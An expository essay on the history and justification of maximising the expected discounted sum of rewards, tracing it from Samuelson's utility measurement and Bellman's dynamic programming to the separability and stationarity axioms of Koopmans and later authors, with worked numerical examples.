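# Maximising the sum of rewards: a convenient assumption and the attempts to justify it afterwards

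## What the standard objective says

Researchers in artificial intelligence and economics usually describe an agent with a goal as something that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot, or a person in an economist's model. It receives a number, the reward, at every step, and the best way of acting is the one with the highest total on average. This idea is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Economists use much the same formula for a person who weighs consumption now against consumption later.

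Time is divided into steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single positive or negative number for how good that step was. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses a maze as an example. The designer might assign −1 to every step, so that short routes do better, or +100 to reaching the goal and −10 to hitting an obstacle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces one run, with its own sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on.

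The objective is to find the policy with the highest value of

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the starting step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the dots stand for the rewards at all later steps, up to the last one or without end. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number usually between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so r₂ is multiplied by γ² and r₃ by γ³. The sum inside the brackets is the return of one whole run. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can lead to many different runs. E denotes the expected value, which is the average of the returns of all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes this model, with γ held constant, as the one underlying almost all analysis in the field.

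Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes for the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when a run never ends. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. It also gives more weight to earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of rewards.

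*Decision Processes*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a small example that includes all the parts. Sam decides every weekend whether to party or relax. When healthy, Sam gets a reward of 10 for partying and 7 for relaxing. When sick, Sam gets 2 for partying and 0 for relaxing. If Sam is healthy, partying brings a 30% chance of being sick the next weekend, and relaxing a 5% chance. If Sam is sick, the chance of recovering is 50% after relaxing and 10% after partying.

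Suppose Sam starts healthy, always relaxes when sick, and only has to choose what to do on healthy weekends. Over an endless series of weekends with γ = 0.9, partying has an expected return of about 67 and relaxing about 65. With γ = 0.99, partying has an expected return of about 630 and relaxing about 638. Sam's health risks and the rewards for each weekend are the same in both calculations, but the higher γ gives more weight to the weekends Sam will later lose to illness, which reverses the choice.

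### Five assumptions in the formula

The standard objective requires everything that matters about a step to fit into one number. A delivery robot may be fast but also break things, and the formula cannot score speed and damage separately. Whoever writes the reward therefore has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a broken vase. Any two runs can then be compared.

The formula then adds the rewards from each step. Addition is one aggregation function, a rule that turns a sequence of rewards into one number. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists many others, including the minimum, the maximum and the mean. Under addition, a reward of 3 on Tuesday contributes the same 3 whatever happened on Monday, and a good step makes up for an equally bad one. The long-run average behaves differently. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations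 of Computational Agents*, \$1,000,000 followed by \$1 at every later step has the same average as nothing followed by \$1 at every later step, because a single payment doesn't affect the mean of an endless sequence. The discounted sums of the two sequences differ by \$1,000,000.

The reward at each step also depends only on the agent's current state and the action it takes there. Researchers call this a Markov reward. (It is a separate condition from the Markov property of the environment, under which the *next state* depends only on the current state and action.) If rewards did not have to be Markov, requiring them to be summed would rule out almost no way of scoring whole histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any such scoring, if the reward at each step is the change in score since the previous step, the rewards add up to the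 final score.

A designer who cares only about the highest point of a run can still express that goal as a sum. The agent earns a reward only when it sets a new record, and the reward is the margin over the old one. A run of 6, 0, 2 then earns 6, 0, 0, which adds up to 6, the highest point. But the reward for the last step depends on the first step, so it isn't Markov unless the designer enlarges the state to store the record so far. Tang and colleagues observe that rewriting a reward to express some other objective often requires this kind of enlargement.

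The standard objective also uses a constant discount factor, so the same γ applies at every step and in every state. With γ = 0.9, waiting from step 5 to step 6 reduces a reward's value by a tenth, and so does waiting from step 50 to step 51. The formula would still make sense if γ varied, with r₂ multiplied by the product of two different factors instead of γ². Pitis builds a version in which the factor depends on the state and the action and can exceed 1 for a while, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run.

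The remaining assumption is that only the average return of an uncertain prospect matters. A policy with a certain return of 10 therefore ranks equal to one that returns 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin, and to one that returns 1,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. These returns are amounts of reward rather than money, so the formula can still accommodate someone who dislikes gambling with money. If the second thousand pounds is given a smaller reward than the first, maximising the average return favours caution about pounds while remaining neutral about risk in reward.

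### Three runs compared

Suppose three deterministic runs of three steps each give the rewards A = (3, 3, 3), B = (0, 0, 10) and C = (6, 0, 2).

| Rule for combining the steps | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (γ = 1) | 9 | 10 | 8 | B |
| Sum with γ = 0.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 | 6.5 | C |
| Worst single step | 3 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Best single step | 3 | 10 | 6 | B |

For C, the sum with γ = 0.5 is 6 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. For B it is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, because the whole reward is delayed by two steps. The rewards are the same in every row. Tang and colleagues make the same observation with three paths through a toy environment, where the sum, mean and maximum can favour different paths.

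Changing only the discount factor can make any of the three runs rank first. C has the highest discounted sum when γ is below about 0.79, A when γ is between about 0.79 and 0.90, and B when γ is higher. So a preference for the steady run A could come from concern for the worst step or from moderate discounting alone, and that one choice doesn't show which.

### Adding over time and averaging over chance

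Returns and expected values are easy to confuse because both are sums. A return adds up the rewards from the steps of one run, weighted by powers of γ. An expected value adds up over possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. A mathematician can usually swap the order of the two sums without changing the result, but they describe different things, because the same agent goes through every step of a run in turn, while only one of the possible runs ever happens.

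The three runs show that adding rewards and averaging over chance are separate claims. Suppose an agent can choose either A for certain or a fair coin toss between B and C, with no discounting. The standard objective ranks the two options equally, because A totals 9 and the toss gives 10 or 8, which average 9. If we still add rewards but judge each option by its worst possible total, A is better, 9 against 8. If we still average but score each run by its best single step, the toss is better, with an average of 8 against 3.

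An ordinary model can average utility over possible outcomes without adding up rewards for each step. In *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), the designer assigns a utility, a number for how desirable an outcome is, to an entire string of actions and observations, so individual steps don't need values of their own. The designer then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

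Adding and averaging therefore need separate defences, and a person could accept one and reject the other. To defend adding, one has to argue that a good Tuesday compensates for a bad Monday, and that Tuesday's worth does not depend on what Monday was like. To defend averaging, one has to argue that an even chance of 20 or nothing is exactly as good as 10 for certain.

Murphy treats 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. The agent then reaches step 1 with probability γ, step 2 with probability γ², and so on, so the plain sum, averaged over all the moments at which the run might stop, equals the discounted sum. On this reading, discounting comes from averaging over an uncertain lifetime, not from impatience, and the rewards still have to be added.

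### Describing, advising and specifying

An economist may use the formula to describe how people choose, a philosopher to argue how one ought to choose, and an engineer to specify what a machine should do. A constant discount factor means something different in each case. As description, it is a claim that people's impatience follows a certain pattern, and psychologists can test it. As advice, it implies that someone whose impatience follows another pattern is making a mistake, and as specification, it is a setting in a program.

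Economics calls the descriptive use positive and the advisory use normative. According to *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, positive economics assumes that a person's ranking of the alternatives governs what they choose, while normative economics aims to help people get alternatives they rank higher. The classic form of the advisory use is expected utility theory, which the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* condenses into one maxim: under uncertainty, prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where value is judged by the agent's own standards. Records of what people choose can refute a description, but they cannot by themselves refute a maxim of this kind, since people may be choosing badly.

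A machine is different because it need not have any preferences before someone supplies them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) uses "reward specification" to mean giving an agent its reward function. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* offers the rule of thumb that a goal should specify what to achieve, but not how. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If this is right, every goal has a suitable reward function.

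Such a specification succeeds when the machine does what its designer wanted. The rewards need not reflect anyone's feelings. A designer can assign −1 to each step in a maze to produce short routes, without regarding each step as a small misfortune. Bowling and colleagues therefore distinguish the case in which the agent that maximises reward also holds the goal from the case in which a designer holds the goal and wants a separate agent to pursue it.

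### Axioms and representation theorems

Much of the argument over the formula relies on axioms, which here are conditions that someone's preferences may or may not meet. One example is transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Because an axiom concerns only preferences, a reader can judge it without first accepting any formula.

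A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obey a given list of axioms exactly when they can be described as maximising a certain formula. Anyone who accepts all the axioms therefore has to accept that description, and anyone whose preferences do not fit it must be breaking at least one axiom.

The theorems also support treating time separately from chance. Bowling and colleagues start from the four axioms of expected utility theory, which imply that an agent acts as if it averaged some score over possible histories. These axioms don't specify how a history's score relates to its steps. Deriving a sum of Markov rewards requires a fifth axiom, about what happens to preferences between two histories when the same step comes before both. Even with all five axioms, the discount factor can differ from one kind of step to another, so a constant γ requires a further assumption.

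## Why adding was adopted: it makes problems solvable

The discounted sum entered economics as a step towards measuring utility. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson published a short note on this problem, using "utility" to mean the satisfaction someone gets from spending an income. Economists could already tell from a person's purchases which of two baskets of goods the person preferred, but not by how much. For example, someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle will buy the holiday whether they think it slightly better or enormously better.

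Samuelson imagined giving a person a fixed amount of money and watching how they spread it over several years, while the unspent part earned interest. Prices and tastes stay constant throughout. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs the method as four assumptions:

1. Spending at a rate of x pounds a year gives a utility U(x), and the size of a difference in utility means something. Only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.
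2. Seen from the start, spending at rate x at time t is worth U(x)e^(−πt). Here π is a constant discount rate, not the number 3.14.
3. The value of a whole plan, from time 0 to time b, is the total of these amounts: J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x)e^(−πt) dt.
4. The person chooses the plan with the highest J that the money allows. With a starting amount S and an interest rate r, the plan has to satisfy S = ∫₀ᵇ x(t)e^(−rt) dt.

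In reinforcement learning terms, U(x) is the reward at each moment, J is the return, and e^(−π) is the discount factor for one year.

Under the best plan, moving a pound from one date to another cannot raise J. A pound spent at time t uses up e^(−rt) pounds of the original money and adds U′(x)e^(−πt) to J, where U′(x) is the extra utility from an extra pound. The gain per original pound must be the same at every date, so U′(x) = λe^((π−r)t) for some constant λ. Suppose π is 2% a year, r is 5%, and the person spends £20,000 a year at the start and £30,000 a year ten years later. An extra pound at the higher level then adds e^(−0.3), or 74%, as much utility as it does at the lower level. Repeating this for every date gives the shape of U. To find π, Samuelson suggested looking for the interest rate at which the person keeps spending constant, because at that rate π equals r.

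The method depends heavily on adding. If last year's spending affected how much someone enjoyed this year's, the gain from an extra pound would involve both years, and an economist could no longer isolate U from the pattern of spending. Choices between single payments at different dates would not isolate it either. Fievet cites a 1982 result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that many pairs of discount rate and utility function fit the same preferences over time. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 with a positive utility u ranks single dated payments exactly as a factor of 0.81 with u² does, because squaring positive numbers keeps them in order. The two pairs can give different rankings when the discounted utilities of several payments are added, so assuming a sum helps to settle which pair is right.

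Samuelson did not believe he had described how people decide. Near the end of the note, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that someone maximises an integral of this form. It would mean that satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant, and that people seek the largest discounted total. He had made the discount rate constant "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", and Fievet observes that no second instance follows.

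Fievet reads the theory of choice over time as a by-product of Samuelson's need for a situation that would force people to compare the sizes of their satisfactions. Spreading money over time was one such situation. Samuelson classed additivity as an axiom that no observation could refute. Fievet thinks this position would be hard to defend today, since an experimenter can test whether what people consume at one date changes what they want at another.

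### How the sum became standard in economics

Earlier economists had many explanations for why people save or fail to. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) begins with John Rae, a Scottish economist who in 1834 named four: the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Nassau Senior stressed the pain of waiting, and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people imagine their future wants poorly. Irving Fisher's diagram of the choice between this year and next was hard to extend beyond two periods. Samuelson's formula could handle any number of periods, and it compressed all these motives into a single discount rate.

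According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted Samuelson's model almost at once, both as a standard for public policy and as an accurate account of behaviour. Samuelson had endorsed neither use. He denied any connection between the utility in his note and welfare, and in 1952 he remarked that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from axioms, which added to the standing of a formula economists were already using.

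Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, not to research showing that it was true. Samuelson's calculation shows the resemblance, since e^(−πt) for impatience and e^(−rt) for interest combine into one exponential. Frederick and colleagues are critics of the model, and it is hard to establish why a whole profession adopted a formula. But it is clear from Samuelson's own reservations that he offered no evidence for the model.

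Economics was also becoming more mathematical. Klein (2007) cites a count by the historian Roger Backhouse, in which the share of theoretical articles in the *American Economic Review* that used algebra rose from 25% in 1940 to 80% in 1960. These economists needed objectives they could maximise on paper, which probably encouraged them to adopt the discounted sum.

### Dynamic programming

The computational argument for adding came mainly from Richard Bellman, an American mathematician. Dreyfus reprints his recollections in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. In the summer of 1949, Bellman was consulting at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, when a colleague suggested that he study decisions made in many stages. He called the method he developed dynamic programming.

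The obvious way to solve such a problem is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each, and choose the best. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, gives the example of two decisions at each of ten stages, which this approach treats as one problem with twenty variables. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argues that this asks for too much information. Someone at step 1 needs a policy for choosing what to do when they reach step 15, but doesn't need to know the choice in advance.

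Bellman based dynamic programming on the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. If the shortest way through a maze goes through a certain doorway, the rest of the route must be the shortest way out from that doorway. Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976) point out in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems* that Bellman did not justify the principle in a precise mathematical form. A colleague also complained that it was not rigorous. Bellman recalled replying that it was not even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

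Bellman's 1954 formulation aimed to maximise some function of the final state, and sums came in through the examples. In one of them, a miner has two gold mines and a delicate machine. Each time the miner uses the machine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or breaks for good, and the miner wants as much gold as possible before that happens. Adding requires no questionable assumption about value here, because gold from Monday and gold from Tuesday make one larger pile. The chance that the machine survives each use acts as a discount factor.

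Averaging was adopted with less argument. Bellman wrote that once chance affects the outcome, it is in general "meaningless to speak of maximizing the return", because the same policy can produce many returns. He then wrote that "we must agree" to judge a policy by some average value, but gave no reason for preferring the average to alternatives such as the worst case.

By 1957 the recursion had its modern form. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied a factory machine that can produce defective items or break down, with probabilities that depend on how long ago someone last checked each part. The owner must decide when to inspect and replace parts. At every stage, the expected cost of the remaining items is the cost of the current decision plus the expected cost from the next state onwards. These costs are sums of money, which accountants already add. The equation has no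 discount factor. Furukawa and Iwamoto credit David Blackwell with formulating the version that maximises an expected discounted sum over an endless future.

### Bellman's equation, line by line

Let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Let a be the action taken now, r(s,a) the reward it brings, and s′ the next state, which may depend on chance.

(1) V(s) = max over policies of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

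(2) V(s) = max over policies of E[ r₀ + γ( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ) ]

(3) V(s) = max over policies of { r(s,a) + γ E[ expected return from s′ onwards ] }

(4) V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Line 1 is the standard objective. Line 2 splits the return into the reward now and γ times a return of the same form starting one step later, which requires additivity and a constant discount factor. Some other aggregation functions also split this way. For example, the highest reward in a run is the larger of the first reward and the highest of the rest. But the median of a run can't be calculated from the first reward and the median of the rest. If the first reward is 0, the later rewards (1, 5, 9) and (4, 5, 9) both have a median of 5, but the medians of the whole runs are 3 and 4.5.

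**Line 3 needs averaging.** The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the current reward can come out of the brackets, and the rest can be averaged separately for each possible next state. Suppose instead that the aim is to maximise the chance of a total of at least 10. At the last step, the agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a 5% chance of 10. It should take the certain 1 if its total is 9 and gamble if its total is 0, so the best action depends on past rewards. An agent that maximises the average takes the certain 1 in both cases, because earlier rewards add the same amount to both options.

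Line 4 requires the Markov reward and an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The best achievable return from s′ onwards is then V(s′), however the agent got there. The agent can choose the best continuation separately for each next state, because improving one continuation never lowers the average.

This step fails in Samuelson's wine example. If a glass of wine is less enjoyable to someone who drank wine yesterday, the value of today's state depends on what they drank yesterday. A designer can repair the equation by adding yesterday's drink to the state, but this turns a problem with ten states into one with twenty. If the last five days matter, it becomes one with 320.

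When all the conditions hold, the agent can do just as well if it ignores the past. *Markov Strategies in Dynamic Programming* proves a general result of this kind for the expected total return. If the states can be listed one by one and the expected total of the positive rewards is finite, strategies that ignore earlier history can get as close as one likes to the best return that any strategy achieves.

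### What the equation saves

A problem with ten states, two actions and twenty steps, in which nothing depends on chance, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of actions. Trying them all means adding up twenty rewards for each.

Bellman's method works backwards. At the last step there is no future to consider, so for each of the ten states we compare the rewards of the two actions and write down the larger one. At the step before, we take each action's reward and add the number we just wrote down for the state it leads to, multiplied by γ if we are discounting, and keep the larger result. After twenty rounds we have evaluated 10 × 2 × 20 = 400 actions and know the best choice in every state at every step. Trying all the sequences would have given the answer for only one starting state.

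The gap widens quickly as the number of steps grows. With thirty steps, there are more than a billion sequences but only 600 evaluations. If outcomes are partly random, each evaluation becomes an average over at most ten next states. A list of sequences is no longer enough, because the agent has to respond to what happens. With two choices in each of ten states at each of twenty steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ policies, a number with 61 digits.

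An endless run has no last step to work back from, so we guess a value for every state and apply the equation repeatedly. Suppose Sam chooses every weekend whether to party or relax, with γ = 0.9, and both health states start with a value of 0. The first round gives 10 for healthy and 2 for sick, and the second gives 16.84 and 5.4. After one round, partying looks better even when Sam is sick, because only the present weekend counts so far. After two rounds, relaxing looks better when Sam is sick. The values keep rising towards about 67.1 and 54.9. At those values, a healthy Sam gets 67.1 from partying and 66.8 from relaxing, and a sick Sam gets 54.9 from relaxing and 52.5 from partying.

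This procedure converges because γ is below 1. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, they differ by at most 9 after we put both through the equation. The current reward is the same in each and cancels. Neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can widen the gap, and multiplying by γ = 0.9 shrinks it. Sam's values start at 0 and are within 0.35 of the correct ones after 50 rounds. Bellman relied on successive approximations of this kind because most of his equations had no solution he could write as a formula.

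Even this method fails when a problem has too many states. Ten quantities with ten possible values each make ten billion states. Bellman called this difficulty the curse of dimensionality. It affects additive objectives too, and rewards that depend on history make it worse because they enlarge the state.

### What reinforcement learning inherited

A reinforcement learning program usually does not know the rewards or the probabilities in advance, so it cannot work backwards. It can still use Bellman's equation to correct its estimates. Suppose it currently values a state at 50, takes an action, receives a reward of 10 and arrives in a state it values at 60. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate from this step is 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. The program moves its old estimate part of the way towards 64. If it moves a tenth of the way, for example, the estimate becomes 51.4. The program can learn this way from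 every step, without waiting for the run to end, because the return splits into the immediate reward and the discounted return that follows.

Reinforcement learning adopted the objective of maximising the sum of rewards together with the methods that depended on it. Pitis describes the original motive as practical and gives two examples. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, valued the model because it allows "precise theoretical statements". Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in 2004 work on learning a reward function from an expert's behaviour, called rewards "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of a task".

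These reasons support different parts of the formula. The wish for precise theorems is a reason to add and discount rewards, since the convergence argument above uses both. Abbeel and Ng's point supports describing tasks by rewards, but gives little reason to combine those rewards in any particular way. A reward of −1 for every step in a maze still defines the task after someone moves a wall, while a recorded route may lead into the wall. But the same rewards would be just as compact and transferable if the agent maximised the reward of its worst or median step instead of the sum.

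None of this was a problem while people applied the model to one well-defined task at a time. Pitis notes that the model has worked well for games, and that Bellman's 1957 process arose from the problem of replacing equipment. It became a problem when researchers began to assume that the same form could represent human preferences in general. Pitis remarks that nobody had justified this assumption directly from axioms.

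### Convenient, true or harmless

People can adopt the same assumption with different beliefs about it. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate to simplify his calculation, and said so. The factory owner who adds up repair bills correctly believes that the total is what the repairs cost. Someone else may think an assumption is false but makes too little difference to matter. For example, a firm planning its deliveries for the coming week can ignore interest, because at 5% a year a week's delay changes the value of a payment by about 0.1%.

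We can defend an assumption as a simplification if it makes the work easier and we remember that we made it. To claim that the assumption is true, we need evidence about the people or the costs concerned. To claim that it is harmless, we need to change it and see whether the decision changes. The discount factor fails this test in Sam's example, because raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes relaxing better than partying.

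The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* discusses whether the well-being of successive generations should be combined by the same kind of formula used for the moments of one person's life. It calls this doubtful, then adds that there is little evidence we would be "way off the mark" in assuming so. That may be a sensible working assumption, but the lack of evidence does not tell us much if nobody has looked for a difference.

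In economics, Samuelson proposed the discounted sum as a simplification that he thought arbitrary. Within a few years, and without new evidence, other economists were treating it as a description of behaviour. Bellman was wary of explanations given afterwards, writing that "scientific developments can always be made logical and rational with sufficient hindsight." He compared the results to Monday morning quarterbacking, the habit of explaining after a football match what the players should have done.

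### The case for a solvable problem

There is still a good case for choosing an objective because one can solve it. A factory manager is better off with a good schedule based on a slightly wrong objective than with a perfect objective and no schedule. Bellman had developed dynamic programming for decisions that involve chance. For control problems without chance, such as returning a system to equilibrium as quickly as possible, he and his colleagues at first used the calculus of variations, an older method for finding the best path or curve. He recalled filling hundreds of pages with calculations for dozens of problems, each of which needed its own trick. A small change to a problem could alter the whole solution. He saw only later that dynamic programming could handle these problems too. He came to think that theories "stand or fall, ultimately, upon numbers", and that finding an effective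 algorithm was harder and more useful than proving that a solution exists. The preface to *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1957) presents his approach as a "new and versatile mathematical tool".

This defence is stronger the closer the convenient objective is guaranteed to be to the intended one. Suppose a designer wants a high sum of rewards minus a penalty for monotony, and the penalty is never more than 5 points per run. Without the penalty, the reward is Markov and the problem is easy. The policy with the highest expected sum then falls at most 5 points short of the best possible policy by the designer's real standard, because no other policy has a higher expected sum and the penalty can subtract only 5. If typical returns are around 1,000, that loss is worth accepting to make the problem easy. If the penalty has no limit, there is no such guarantee. A more powerful search may even produce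 worse results, because it is better at finding monotonous runs that score well only because the formula ignores monotony.

Bellman did not think his methods suited every kind of decision. For problems of society, he wrote, "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". To improve a model, he went back from the equations to the physical process they described, and asked how realistic his original assumptions had been and which effects he had ignored.

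The defence also weakens as computers improve, at least for small problems. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second can get through all 1,048,576 sequences of the twenty-step problem in about a thousandth of a second, and rank them by their median, their worst step or any other measure the designer chooses. Convenience is no longer much of a reason to add rewards in that problem, though the same computer would need more than 36 years to check every sequence of a sixty-step one.

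## When adding over time is correct: separability and stationarity

Adding up rewards is correct if an agent's preferences are separable, meaning that what happens at some steps never changes how the agent ranks the possibilities at the others. A constant discount factor is correct too if the preferences are also stationary, meaning that putting the same first step before two sequences never changes which one the agent prefers. Economists proved both results around 1960. Anyone who doubts the formula can therefore ask whether these two conditions are reasonable.

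### Two conditions on preferences

To test separability, we choose some of the steps, fix what happens at all the others, and rank the possibilities for the chosen steps. The chosen steps are separable if this ranking stays the same however we fix the others. Suppose someone prefers the run (3, 0, 0) to (1, 3, 0). If the first two steps are separable, this person must also prefer (3, 0, 3) to (1, 3, 3), because the third step is again the same in both runs.

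Preferences are weakly separable if each step on its own passes this test, and strongly separable if every group of steps does. *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates the difference with flats, using their features in place of steps. At £500 a month, someone prefers a flat of 50 square metres in the centre to one of 40 at the beach, but at £400 they prefer the one at the beach. They may still prefer a better price, size or location whenever the other two features stay the same, so weak separability can hold. Strong separability fails because the price changes how they rank combinations of size and location.

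Preferences are stationary if putting the same first step before two sequences, which delays both by one step, never changes how they rank. Formally, for every a, x and y, (a, x) is at least as good as (a, y) exactly when x is at least as good as y, where (a, x) is the first step a followed by the sequence x.

An agent can have separable preferences that are not stationary. Suppose it adds up rewards with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It then prefers a reward of 10 now to 16 at the next step, because their weighted values are 10 and 8. If we put a step with no reward before both, it prefers the 16, because the weighted values become 5 and about 5.3. Preferences can also be stationary without being strongly separable, as a longer example below shows.

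Many rules fail stationarity. If we judge a run by its worst step, (3, 3) beats (0, 10), but adding a first step of 0 to both runs makes them tie.

### How the conditions produce the discounted sum

An additive representation of preferences over lists scores each item so that the better list always has the higher total. According to *Separability*, the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over lists of at least three items have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. The theorem needs a further technical condition when the set of possibilities is infinite.

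Applied to time, the theorem gives a total of the form V₁(first step) + V₂(second step) + V₃(third step) + …, in which each step can have its own scoring rule. When two sequences share a first step, V₁ adds the same amount to both, so their ranking depends only on V₂, V₃ and the rest. Stationarity requires this ranking to match the one V₁, V₂ and the rest would give if the remaining sequences started now. Two additive scores that always give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point. With a suitable choice of zero, V₂ is therefore V₁ multiplied by some constant γ, V₃ is V₂ multiplied by the same γ, and so on. If we write u for V₁, the total is u(first) + γu(second) + γ²u(third) + …, which is the discounted sum.

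The Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans worked with endless sequences. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, set out to show that a few simple postulates imply impatience. Fonseca, in *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, lists five:

1. Continuity: a slight change in a sequence never makes its value jump.
2. Sensitivity: a change in the first step alone can make a difference.
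3. Non-complementarity: the ranking of first steps does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first step.
4. Stationarity, as above.
5. Boundedness: there is a best sequence and a worst one.

Sensitivity rules out the long-run average, which doesn't change when the reward at any single step changes. Fonseca interprets sensitivity ethically by treating each step as a generation. Without it, a planner could starve the first generation to bring a small benefit to every later one, and give the loss no weight.

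These five postulates are not enough to derive a sum. In *Recursive Utility*, Becker and Boyd (2002) prove from similar postulates that the value of a sequence depends only on the values of its first step and of everything after it: U = W(u(first), U(rest)). The discounted sum is the special case in which W adds its first argument to γ times its second. Fonseca's sketch reaches the sum by assuming additive separability partway through.

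The missing condition is that the first two steps are separable from all later ones, as in the comparison of (3, 0) with (1, 3) above. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call this initial-tradeoff independence and list it with stationarity as Koopmans's two intuitive axioms. By stationarity, if steps 1 and 2 are separable, so are steps 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. A theorem by the economist William Gorman about overlapping groups then implies that every group of steps is separable.

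### What Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired

Koopmans returned to the subject in 1972, but Bleichrodt and colleagues found gaps in both versions. Koopmans never stated which sequences the agent must be able to rank. If it must rank all of them, the other axioms imply that utility has an upper limit, even without the boundedness postulate.

To see why, suppose γ is 0.5 and utility has no limit. Some sequence then has utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each step adds 1 to the discounted sum, so the sum is infinite, and the sequence must rank above every sequence with a finite sum. The sequences with finite sums have no highest score, because we can always improve one a little, and those with infinite sums have no lowest score, because we can always make one a little worse. This leaves a break in the scale of scores, but Koopmans had assumed a scale without breaks. Avoiding the break requires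 ruling out infinite sums, which means limiting utility. Leonard Savage's well-known axioms for choice under uncertainty also imply a limit on utility, though they don't state one.

Restricting the ranking to sequences with finite discounted sums would be a circular repair, because the axioms would then rely on the formula they are supposed to justify. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead use two conditions on preferences. First, every sequence in the ranking must be as good as some constant sequence. Second, if a sequence is better than a constant one, it must stay better when that constant replaces all its outcomes from any sufficiently late period onward, a condition they call tail robustness. These two conditions, together with ordinary ordering and continuity conditions, sensitivity, and Koopmans's two intuitive axioms, hold exactly when the agent maximises a finite discounted sum.

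| Condition | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Ranking by the first step, and using later steps only to break ties |
| Sensitivity | Ranking by the long-run average |
| Stationarity | Ranking by the worst step |
| Initial-tradeoff independence | Letting step 3 decide whether (3, 0) beats (1, 3) |
| An equally good constant sequence | A sequence better than every constant one |
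| Tail robustness | A discount factor above 1 |

The last row excludes an agent that prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread to cake for ever. A discount factor γ of exactly 1 is also excluded, because the value R of receiving the same thing for ever must equal u + γR, where u is its value at one step. If γ is 1, u must be 0 for everything, so the agent is indifferent between all options. The axioms therefore imply impatience in endless problems, although impatience is not itself an axiom.

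### Single rewards cannot identify the discount factor

Under this theorem, an agent's preferences determine its discount factor exactly, but only because the agent ranks whole sequences. Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*, studied choices between single dated outcomes, such as one payment today or a larger one next year. Many discount factors fit those choices equally well.

As we saw, squaring positive utilities turns a factor of 0.9 into 0.81 without changing any ranking. Raising them to any other positive power k also preserves the rankings. The value of an outcome x after t steps changes from δᵗf(x) to (δᵏ)ᵗf(x)ᵏ, so the factor becomes δᵏ and the utility becomes f(x)ᵏ. By choosing k, we can turn 0.9 into any number between 0 and 1. For example, 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about 0.5, so if a factor of 0.9 fits someone's choices, a factor of 0.5 does too.

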